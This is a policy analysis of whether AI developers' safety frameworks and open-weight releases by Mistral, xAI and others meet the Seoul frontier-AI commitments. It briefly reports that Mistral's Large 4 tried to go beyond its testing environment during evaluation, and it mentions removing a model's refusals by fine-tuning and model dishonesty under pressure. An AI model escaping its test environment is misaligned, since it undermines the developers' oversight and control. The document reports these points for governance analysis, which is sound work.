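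Meta made a similar change to its hacking scenarios. In the 2025 text, the test was whether a model could automate an attack for much less than hackers charge on the black market. If rivals' models made hackers cheaper to hire, it would have been harder for a new model to meet that test. Meta now compares the cost and time with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". This should solve the problem. However, Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a model that Meta itself is developing, so on a literal reading rivals' models would still be part of the baseline, which is probably not what Meta intended.

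The 2026 text still has a moving baseline in its definition of an uplift study, which is a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". A study could therefore find that Meta's new model gives little uplift towards a catastrophe on Meta's list because the control group already had a model almost as good. Those existing models could include Meta's own earlier ones, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only to what *another* developer has done.

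Meta did remove one way in which rivals' behaviour could affect its own. Under the 2025 text, Meta based its choice of mitigations partly on those "applied to existing models in the same class". If other developers had done little to make such models safe, Meta could have cited this as a reason to do little too. The equivalent passage in the 2026 text omits those words.

Anthropic's 2025 policy resembled OpenAI's. Under it, Anthropic assessed a model's dangers against a fixed 2023 baseline but could reconsider the required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic promised to remain more conservative than that developer and to push for regulation.

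The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess both overall and marginal risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could therefore report that AI companies together are creating an unacceptable risk even if its own models add little to it.

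**Google** went further than the others in 2025 by making its whole framework conditional. Its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because some safeguards have much less social value if only one company applies them. Google could also lower the security around a model's weights if the model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". That provision affects open releases because security is the part of the framework that would otherwise keep the weights private.

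Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google can still consider comparable public models when it judges whether a model's residual risk is acceptable. Its threshold for weapons of mass destruction, in the version that METR quotes, uses a baseline without generative AI. So Google, like OpenAI and like Anthropic in 2025, uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but can consider currently available models when deciding how to respond.

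### Do these clauses fit the Seoul text?

The Seoul commitments do not mention marginal risk, but two parts of the text support using it. Paragraph II concerns severe risks "posed by a model or system", and a sensible measure of the risk a model poses is how much it adds to existing risk. The notes also let companies define thresholds partly by "other relevant risk factors", and whether attackers already have an equally good model is clearly relevant to how much harm a release would do.

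A company could therefore set its threshold at "significantly more help than people can get from models they can already download". Microsoft's framework comes close to this. The company would still have to explain its choice, and outsiders might find the explanation weak, but the pledge does not rule out such a threshold.

A moving baseline, however, makes it harder to check, as the notes require, whether a model has crossed a threshold. Evaluators can give a control group only the tools of 2021 and get a result that will still mean the same thing next year. If they compare a model with the best available rivals, the answer can change between the test and the release. This happened to OpenAI, because two strong open models came out while it was testing gpt-oss. A company that uses a moving baseline should at least publish which models it compared and when.

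A clause that takes effect only after a model has crossed a threshold is harder to defend, because the company has already declared risk above that threshold intolerable. Paragraph IV then allows the company to go ahead only if mitigations bring the residual risk back below the threshold. A rival's release is not a mitigation, and the paragraph has no exception for competition.

The company could reply that the clause is part of the threshold. On this view, it promised to avoid a risk of a certain size unless other developers had already created that risk, and it published the exception in advance. This is a reasonable defence of a specific clause like OpenAI's, because anyone can read the conditions and ask whether OpenAI has met them.

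The defence doesn't work if a company invents the exception when it has a model ready to publish. A company that quietly decided its old threshold no longer mattered because a rival had passed it would break both paragraph IV and its promise to publish such changes.

### When withholding a model protects nobody

Suppose that DeepSeek, which has not signed the pledge, publishes the weights of a model that can help with cyberattacks. A signatory then finishes a model with the same abilities, and tests show that the two are equally dangerous with their safeguards removed. If the signatory keeps its weights private, attackers will use DeepSeek's model, so the signatory will have prevented no attacks, and hospitals, researchers and small companies will have one fewer model to choose from.

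Publishing could make people slightly safer. The signatory's model may have better documentation and stronger default safeguards than the models already available, and those safeguards matter for the many users who never remove them. Defenders also get another model to work with, and in cybersecurity they need tools as good as the attackers'.

A fixed baseline could still require the signatory to withhold its model, because it compares the model with tools that attackers stopped relying on years ago. Withholding the model would then have drawbacks and no benefit. The marginal argument is right in this situation, and a framework that did not allow it would be too strict.

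Companies sometimes make a different argument, that they will lose business if they are more careful than their rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's worry that a fixed baseline could handicap development is partly a concern about competition. The argument may be true, and it is a good reason to want common rules. But it is not evidence that a particular release is harmless, and a company should not present it as a finding about marginal risk.

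### A rival's closed model is a poor comparison

The example works because attackers can download both models. If DeepSeek had offered its model only as an online service, it could still have filtered its answers and banned attackers, and the signatory's release would have given them a way around those controls.

The rival might also add better filters a month later or withdraw its service after an incident. If another company has meanwhile published the weights of an equally capable model, those weights stay public even if the service that justified their release is gone.

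A company that wants to publish weights should compare its model with others that people can already download. It should test them all in the same way, including after hostile fine-tuning, which OpenAI applied only to its own model, gpt-oss. If a company compared its unaltered model with a rival's fine-tuned one, its release would look safer than it is.

Most of the clauses don't require such care. Google's 2025 phrase "widely available" could include a popular chatbot. Google also requires that the other models have not demonstrably caused severe harm, but this condition is weak for open weights because nobody can monitor most of their users and a new model has had little time to cause harm.

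OpenAI's clause is more useful here, perhaps by accident, because it requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than the other developer's. Published weights can hardly be more protective than a hosted service, even a badly run one, because the service's owner can at least ban users. If the other developer has also published weights, OpenAI would need safeguards that survive a download better than that developer's do, for instance because OpenAI had removed more of the dangerous material from its training data. The clause would therefore rarely help OpenAI publish the weights of a High model, although it might allow weaker filters on ChatGPT. Anthropic's 2025 promise to remain "more conservative" than its competitor had the same effect.

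### How small increases add up

Even a fair comparison between downloadable models can let risk build up if companies repeat it many times. Suppose a company may publish a model if it raises the total risk by less than 5% compared with the day before the release. Ten companies publish one model each, and each model is slightly more capable than the one before it. Each raises the risk by 4%, so all ten pass.

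Each release adds to a total that earlier releases have already raised. If each of *n* releases increases the total by a share *g*, the total grows by (1 + *g*)^*n* − 1. With *g* = 0.04 and *n* = 10, it grows by 1.04^10 − 1 ≈ 0.48, or 48%. No company has broken the 5% rule, and each can truthfully report that its own model made little difference.

Eighteen such releases would more than double the original risk. Eight signatories publish the weights of their strongest models, and if each made one such release a year, they would reach eighteen in a little over two years. Similar releases by other developers that publish strong models, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, would shorten that time.

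With a fixed baseline, the second model would already fail, because it would bring the total to about 8% above the starting point. A copy of the first model would still pass, no matter when it was released. The fixed baseline therefore limits how dangerous any one model can be, while the moving baseline limits only how quickly models can become more dangerous.

But risk does not always accumulate like this. If the nine later models are nearly identical to the first, they may give attackers almost nothing new. If each adds only 0.1%, the total increase is 1.04 × 1.001^9 − 1, or about 4.9%, compared with 4% from the first release alone. Risk can also fall between releases, as software companies fix flaws and governments improve their controls on dangerous materials.

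This reply is convincing for some releases. Muse Glimmer, for example, did worse on Meta's chemical and biological tests than Kimi K3, which people could already download. It is less convincing for open models as a group, because developers usually publish a new flagship to offer something better. Kimi K3 scores almost 17 points higher on Epoch AI's index than gpt-oss-120b, which came out less than a year earlier. General ability is only a rough guide to danger, but a gain of that size suggests that new open models do more than match the ones already available.

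Real evaluations are also far too imprecise to detect an increase of 4%. A study with a few dozen participants might detect only a large difference between two groups. If every developer gives its control group the previous generation of models, every study could find "no significant uplift" while the total keeps rising. OpenAI's researchers warned about this kind of sequence when they published their tests of gpt-oss.

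### Keeping track of the total

A company can avoid most of this problem by using both baselines. In the laboratory example, it would report that its model raises novices' success rate by 2 percentage points over other downloadable models, and that the rate has risen by 17 points since 2021. It might still publish the weights, but it could not call the situation safe merely because its contribution was small. Anthropic's Risk Reports show that a company can include both kinds of assessment in one document. Such reports would be even more useful from companies that publish weights, because those companies cannot reduce their contribution to the risk later.

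Measuring the total does not settle who should stop when it becomes too high. If nine companies have each added a little, the tenth can fairly ask why it should give up its release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. That would prevent a company from becoming the least strict in the industry, but if the baseline weakened, every company could lower its standards to match.

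Shared thresholds would address this more directly. OpenAI now wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability, partly so that cautious companies do not suffer commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It has also called for international standards and for the discussions to cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

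Companies can show restraint before such rules exist. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it is holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, even though it has a clause that could let it relax safeguards in response to a rival. But OpenAI can launch a delayed model later, and a company that holds back weights may see a competitor publish something similar in the meantime. Shared thresholds would need to include developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which never signed the Seoul commitments, because their releases can raise the baseline for every signatory.

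## Have Mistral AI and xAI kept their pledges when publishing weights?

Mistral AI has broken its promise to publish a safety framework and has kept publishing the weights of its best models without one. xAI published a framework about six months after the deadline. Three days later, it released the weights of Grok 2.5, a former flagship model that was a year old.

Deploying a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds, contrary to paragraph IV, would be a more serious breach than failing to publish a framework. There is no evidence that either company has done this. But for most of these releases, nobody outside the company could tell, because it had set no thresholds or the model probably wasn't a frontier model.

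### Mistral's missing framework

In July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a safety framework. Mistral does not appear to have published one since. The institute's index ranked Mistral last of nine companies, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul commitments, both scored higher. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have internal procedures that the experts who scored it could not take into account.

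Mistral may have written a safety framework for European regulators. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and that the EU's code of practice has a chapter on how to do so. Mistral does not say in its documents whether its newest flagship, Large 4, is above that threshold, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

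Training Large 4 probably took more than the limit of 10^25 calculations. Mistral used 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. If each chip performed 10^15 useful calculations per second, a plausible rate for that generation, the cluster would reach the limit in 10^25 ÷ (3,800 × 10^15) ≈ 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days. Even if Mistral has given regulators a framework, that would not fulfill its Seoul promise to publish one.

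The nearest thing Mistral has published to the safety framework it pledged is its *Usage Policy* (2025), a set of rules for customers. The policy bans weapons development, among other things, and Mistral can close the accounts of violators. It does not apply to Mistral's open models or to copies that customers run on their own machines, and it sets no level of danger at which Mistral would withhold a model.

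### Which weights did Mistral publish?

Mistral published the weights of Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, in July 2024, two months after it signed the pledge. According to the encyclopedia article *Mistral AI*, the company had kept the previous Large model closed. The framework it had promised was not due yet, so Mistral had not broken its pledge at the time of the release.

Large 3 followed in December 2025, when the framework was almost ten months overdue. It has 675 billion parameters and a permissive licence, and Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* calls it the company's most capable model so far. Mistral released Small 4 in March 2026 and Medium 3.5 in April, both with open weights.

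Mistral does not publish the weights of all its models. In October 2024 it kept Ministral 3B private but published the weights of Ministral 8B, a model more than twice as large from the same family. Mistral probably withheld the smaller model because it saw a market for one that can run on a phone. Danger can't have been the reason, since it published the larger one.

It is doubtful that any of these models met the Seoul definition of frontier AI, although Mistral placed Large 3 among "frontier" open-source models and lists Medium 3.5 as "frontier-class" in its *Changelog* (2026). On LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, Large 3 scored 1418 points and DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 1423, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*. A five-point gap means that people would prefer DeepSeek's answer about 51% of the time. Large 3 was therefore close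 to the best open models, but those were months behind the best closed ones.

Mistral seems to have done little to show that these models were safe to publish. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave it an F for risk assessment, a grade based on the tests a company has run on its flagship models, not on its promises. NVIDIA, which also distributes Large 3, lists the model's training and testing data as "undisclosed" in *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* (2025). Mistral may have run tests that it did not publish, but outsiders cannot assess them.

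### What does Mistral think about severe risks?

The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leadership consistently plays down frontier risk. In September 2026, executives at American AI companies warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed such arguments as self-serving, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*. ("Le Chonk" is Mistral's nickname for Large 4.)

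Mensch may be right that some of the warnings serve the companies that make them, because strict rules could hurt a smaller competitor that gives its models away. But Mistral signed a pledge about severe risks, and a company that thinks such risks are remote can keep it with fairly little effort. It can describe the dangers it would find intolerable, explain why its models are far from posing them, and publish the tests.

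Mistral writes in its usage policy that technology should be "as neutral as possible" and that users should be able to choose their own controls. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Mistral AI, 2026) describes the model's open licence as part of the company's commitment to "open, accessible, and customizable AI". Mistral also provides some of the tools for those controls. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images for unsafe content (Mistral AI, 2026). This helps businesses that want to run Mistral's models responsibly.

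### Large 4

Mistral released Large 4 more carefully. On 6 October 2026 it offered a preview through its API and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Computertrends reported that during those weeks cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and government bodies tested a version with reduced moderation and extended cyber abilities. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days after the date it originally gave.

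The reduced moderation made these tests more relevant to an open release, and the preview gave Mistral three weeks to reconsider the release.

Mistral announced the release before the tests had finished and does not appear to have named any result that would have stopped it, so it is not clear what would have changed the plan. The preview was also unfinished. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral said that its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers, was "still in flight" and that it expected large improvements within weeks. If that training went on until the release, the partners spent part of their time on an earlier and probably weaker model than the one released.

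Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which it calls the highest rate measured for an open model. This rate is useful to a company that runs the model as a service for its own staff, but it is weak evidence about the safety of the published weights, since OpenAI reduced the refusal rate of gpt-oss to nearly zero with a little training. According to news.at, Mistral also concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. Mistral did not give a threshold for how much easier would be too much.

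Mistral publicised only cybersecurity tests, and it is unclear whether it also tested how much the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it. People who download the weights will have to build their own safeguards against this.

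Mistral's best argument for publishing is that defenders need the model. To protect software, a security team often has to prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it, and closed models may refuse to help. Mistral also argues that losing access to a model in the middle of an attack is enough to put a team in danger. These are real problems, and an open model solves them. But attackers also need to exploit flaws, and they can download the same model. Mistral replies that attackers already bypass the safeguards of closed models, which is true, though the companies behind those models can at least ban the attackers they catch.

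### Is Large 4 a frontier model?

Mistral's Large 4 preview is probably not the best open model overall. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 38 points on its general index, behind at least five Chinese open models, the best of which scored 46.

The answer is less obvious in cybersecurity. Mistral says that Large 4 ranks among the top five models in the world on Artificial Analysis's cyber index. The table shows some of the scores that Tom's Hardware printed. The index appears to be a simple average of three tests. Large 4 does best on CyberGym, which requires a model to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it.

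| Model | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (closed) | 68% | 27% | 74% | 56 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open) | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |

GPT-6 Astra came far behind because it declined some of the tasks. If it had matched Large 4's 82% on CyberGym, its index score would have been (63 + 37 + 82) ÷ 3 ≈ 61, eleven points above Large 4. So Large 4 ranks high partly because other models refused tasks, and its underlying ability is probably below the frontier.

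An attacker may not care about this distinction, because an ability that a closed model refuses to use is less useful to them. They would care more that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was already available to download and scored higher on the index than Large 4. Mistral could therefore have argued in a framework that its release added little risk.

### xAI's late framework

xAI dated its first draft 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline. But xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) (RMF stands for risk management framework) was expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development". This excluded every model xAI had, as well as Grok 3, which it launched a week later. On the day its framework was due, xAI had a document but no rules for any model it was about to release.

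xAI promised an updated version within three months. It missed that date as well, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline*, reported in May. xAI (2025) finally issued its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August, over six months after the Seoul deadline and more than three months after its own.

The framework covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and set a numerical limit for each:

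- **Malicious use.** The model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", meaning requests it is supposed to refuse.
- **Loss of control.** The model should be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

xAI's numerical limits were a promising start, because numbers are easier to check than phrases such as "significant uplift". But the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the limits "near-meaningless", which is mostly right.

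xAI's limit for misuse measures how often a model refuses, not how dangerous it is. A weak model that answers every question about nerve agents with nonsense would fail, while a model with expert knowledge of them would pass if it refused often enough. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by their safeguards, and this one has some value for a chatbot but almost none for published weights, because someone who downloads them can remove the refusals. Mistral's Large 4 answers 3.4% of malicious cyber requests by Mistral's count, so it would pass xAI's 5% limit if the two companies asked similar questions, but that result would not apply to copies altered in this way.

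The limit for loss of control is extremely lax, since a model could lie under pressure in 49% of the tests and still pass, and a model that lies that often should not be trusted much. According to the critique, MASK also has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own. This goes a little too far, because a developer who can't trust a model's answers will find it harder to notice such aims.

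xAI also defined catastrophic misuse by the number of deaths and the economic damage to expect from it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). This is closer to what the Seoul commitments mean by a severe risk. Unfortunately, there is no way to convert a refusal rate into a number of deaths.

### What happens if a Grok model crosses a limit?

xAI called its limits "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which suggests that it would not deploy a model that failed them. METR counted xAI's framework among the nine with conditions for halting deployment. Yet in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

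Both findings can be correct. xAI had a condition, but the framework did not specify who would check it or could stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) records that the August framework identified no oversight body. According to the critique, xAI also did not report whether it had met its own limit for misuse.

xAI does not appear to have replied to the institute's finding, and it did not answer the survey for the index. Nor had it replied to the critique when the author republished it a week later under the same title, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

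But xAI has since changed the text twice. On 31 December 2025 it issued a new version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025), which cites California's law on frontier AI and still describes quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize". A rewritten version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June, almost four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

The June version contains the kind of rule the institute found missing. xAI must evaluate a model before releasing it to the public, and will release it only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety. If they are not, xAI can restrict some functions to trusted users, or add safeguards and assess the model again. The document now covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

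However, xAI now refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without giving their values, and to benchmarks without naming them. Outsiders now know what should happen if a model crosses a limit, which they didn't in 2025, but they no longer know where the limits are.

### Does xAI's framework cover open weights?

xAI's framework has no specific rule about publishing weights, but the general rule in the June version should apply. That rule covers "making available on the market", a term from EU law, and the AI Act's preamble lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market. xAI also promises to consider the model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing mitigations.

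The mitigations in xAI's framework would mostly fail once someone had downloaded the weights, as would most of the safeguards in other companies' frameworks. xAI lists training the model to refuse harmful requests, a system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation), and filters for questions about weapons. In an emergency, xAI may also revoke users' accounts or shut the system down. After an open release, it could still search software repositories and public forums for signs of misuse, a form of monitoring the framework mentions.

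xAI's tests of its closed models show the same focus on people who type prompts. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers use known tricks to get round its refusals. Outside evaluators also tried an early version, with a focus on catastrophic risks. This is reasonable evidence for a model that people can reach only through xAI's service, but not for a download.

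### Grok 2.5 and the promise to open Grok 3

xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 on 23 August 2025. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, said that it had been the company's best model the year before, and that Grok 3 would become open source in about six months.

By then Grok 2.5 was no longer a frontier model on any ordinary reading, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 two weeks earlier. It could much more plausibly be called one in 2024, when xAI first offered it as a service. But xAI had no framework at that time and, according to the critique, published its first model card only in August 2025. The pledge never led to a public assessment of Grok 2.5, because by the time xAI had a framework, the model was too old for the pledge to cover.

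xAI's own framework was not so clearly limited to frontier models. It dealt with the "development, deployment, and release of AI models such as Grok", which could easily include Grok 2.5. If so, xAI should have checked that the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. It does not appear to have published such a check, or any other safety assessment, with the weights. xAI had apparently added instructions against misuse to its chatbot's system prompt that same month, but a downloaded model doesn't come with those.

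The release was still probably harmless. OpenAI had published gpt-oss less than three weeks earlier, so someone looking for a capable open model to misuse would have had little reason to choose Grok 2.5.

The six months in which Musk promised to release Grok 3's weights ended in February 2026, and it is unclear whether xAI has released them. xAI has missed deadlines before, so a delay would not by itself show that it had found a danger. Musk also did not make the promise conditional on test results, much as Mistral announced the release of Large 4 before its partners had finished testing.

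Grok 3 would be a slightly harder case than Grok 2.5. CSET counts it among the models in the AI Act's systemic-risk category, which the Act's exemptions for open models do not cover. However, Grok 3 would probably be too old to count as a frontier model under the Seoul commitments.

### The verdicts

The table lists separate verdicts on the duty to publish a framework and the promise not to deploy a model that exceeds the company's thresholds.

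| Release | Had the company broken its duty to publish? | Did the release break the no-deployment promise? | Reason for the second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | No, the framework was not due | Impossible to judge | No thresholds yet |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Yes | Impossible to judge | No thresholds, and probably not a frontier model |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 | Yes | Impossible to judge | No thresholds, and probably not a frontier model |
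| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Yes | Impossible to judge | No thresholds, and close to the frontier only in cybersecurity |
| Grok 2.5, August 2025 | Yes, by missing the deadline, but xAI had published by then | No | No longer a frontier model |

One could argue for a harsher verdict on Mistral. Under paragraph IV, a company goes ahead with a model only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below its thresholds. A company without thresholds cannot make that judgement, so it should not deploy frontier models. On this reading, if Large 4 counts as a frontier model, Mistral broke its commitment by releasing it, even if the model is safe.

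Mistral could reply that paragraph IV describes what a company will do when a model reaches a threshold, so it requires nothing of a company that has set no thresholds. This reading fits the wording slightly better. But it would let a company escape the pledge's most demanding promise by ignoring an easier one, which the signatories can hardly have intended.

It seems fairest to hold Mistral responsible for the missing thresholds, which paragraph II required it to set, and to leave open whether any of its models was too dangerous to publish. Mistral could still settle that question for Large 4 by publishing thresholds and the results of its partners' tests.

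## Who can check a release against the pledge, and what follows from a breach?

Nobody has the job of checking releases against the Seoul commitments, and a signatory that breaks them risks little more than criticism. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a safety framework, but they can rarely tell whether a particular release exceeded the company's thresholds.

Laws in the European Union and California now give parts of some frameworks legal force. Neither law exempts the most powerful models even if their weights are public, but several of the signatories that publish the weights of their best models may fall outside both laws.

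### What an outsider would need

To show that a release broke the promise in paragraph IV, an outsider would need a threshold the company stated beforehand, a test result for the model as released, and a rule for what the company does when a result crosses the threshold.

| Open release | Stated threshold | Published result | Rule linking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, after hostile fine-tuning in two areas | Yes |
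| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Yes | Partly; Meta inferred two of three ratings from a closed model | Yes, for frontier models |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | No | Bias only, nothing on severe misuse | A committee may have to approve |
| Large 4 (Mistral AI) | No | Refusal rate for cyberattack requests | No |

Only gpt-oss has all three. Even for gpt-oss, a critic who interpreted the same results differently from OpenAI could not prove a breach, because OpenAI's threshold for biology depends on whether a model "meaningfully" helps novices.

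Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, as the British and American government institutes did with the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.2. But Z.AI had set no threshold to compare their findings against. A bad result after a release also shows only that the model is dangerous, not that the company knew or failed to check.

### No inspector and no penalty

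In the text that AGORA reproduces, the signatories agree that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they do not say who should do it. Paragraph II leaves the assessment to the companies. In Paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsider does. The text contains no penalty and no procedure for removing a signatory.

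The British government does not appear to have reviewed whether the companies kept their word. The only change it has recorded on the pledge's official page since publication is the addition of the later signatories. By May 2024, Politico had reported that three of the four developers that agreed at Bletchley to testing before deployment had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. That month, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* asked the technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

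There is also no known compliance review by a later summit. Participants at the Paris summit discussed thresholds but left several questions open. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists these questions, which include how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. Paragraph IV was meant to settle the second question.

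Because there is no inspector, the main pressure on companies comes from public grades such as those in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on securing model weights.

### How much can outsiders verify in the frameworks?

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, tried to measure what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to. For *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they drew up 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance.

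A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it omits the practice, 50% if it covers the practice moderately well, and 100% if its commitment is exemplary. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 came third with 24%, though the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. NVIDIA, with 16%, and Cohere, in last place with 8%, both publish the weights of their strongest models.

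The researchers calculated the 54% figure, for a company that adopts every best practice, by taking the highest score any company received on each criterion. Suppose company A scores 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and company B scores 0% and 60%. Their averages are 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 70%.

Choosing the best of twelve scores 65 times produces a figure well above the median even if some of the differences come from chance or the graders' judgement. The gap between 18% and 54% therefore overstates how far the typical company lags behind. Still, each of these practices appears in some company's published framework, so the others can't easily argue that such promises are impossible.

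The low scores matter here because many of them concern things an outsider would need to check:

- **Limits.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities.
- **Safeguards.** The researchers found no measurable standard for safeguards in any framework, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round refusals. (This seems to overlook xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries.)
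- **Outside evaluators.** No company promised to let evaluators write up their findings without interference.
- **Audits.** G42 promised a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised a similar review about once a year, limited to procedure. Most of the others promised little or nothing of the kind.

These scores measure what companies wrote. A company could score well even if it set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or ignored them. It would score badly if its internal procedures were careful but its document lacked detail.

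The researchers also found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. In several places xAI replaced "would" with "may". Google DeepMind removed a benchmark that defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The signatories promised to give reasons for such changes. Failure to do so may be one of the easiest breaches to find, because an outsider can compare two versions of a document without needing any test results.

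In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and explained why at length. It is less clear whether an explanation is enough, because the pledge's clause on changes refers to the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)", which include the promise in paragraph IV not to deploy. Read literally, the clause might let a signatory abandon that promise as long as it says why. More plausibly, it lets companies change how they keep the promise but still requires them to keep it, since otherwise the pledge would require only an explanation.

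### European law gives open models few exemptions

The EU's AI Act sets four basic duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two.

An open-weight model qualifies for the open-source exemption in Article 53(2), quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.2*, only if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it and its developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence does not count as open source if it allows only non-commercial use or requires companies with many users to seek separate permission, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*.

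The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, states that an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt such models from the rules. According to Arab 48's summary, developers must test their models adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. They must also notify the Commission while developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

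Under the European rules, the developer of a very large model has the same safety duties whether or not it publishes the weights. The threshold for these duties is fixed, whereas the Seoul definition of frontier AI changes as the best models improve, so a developer can't escape the European rules by waiting until rivals have overtaken its model.

But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 calculations, so it would fall below the limit even though it might be very capable. The Commission can designate such a model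 as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the danger.

Outsiders can get the parameter count (*N*) from published weights but not the number of training tokens (*D*), so they usually have to rely on the developer to learn whether an open model is above the limit.

### Who signed the European code?

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its Safety and Security chapter must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The requirement that mitigations withstand fine-tuning is probably the hardest of these to meet when weights are published.

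The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists eight Seoul signatories that have signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and the other eleven are not listed. Eight Seoul signatories publish the weights of their strongest models, and of these only Cohere, IBM and Mistral signed the whole code.

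Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI because it thought the code restricted innovation, but it still has to comply with the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). A developer that has not signed must show its compliance in some other way.

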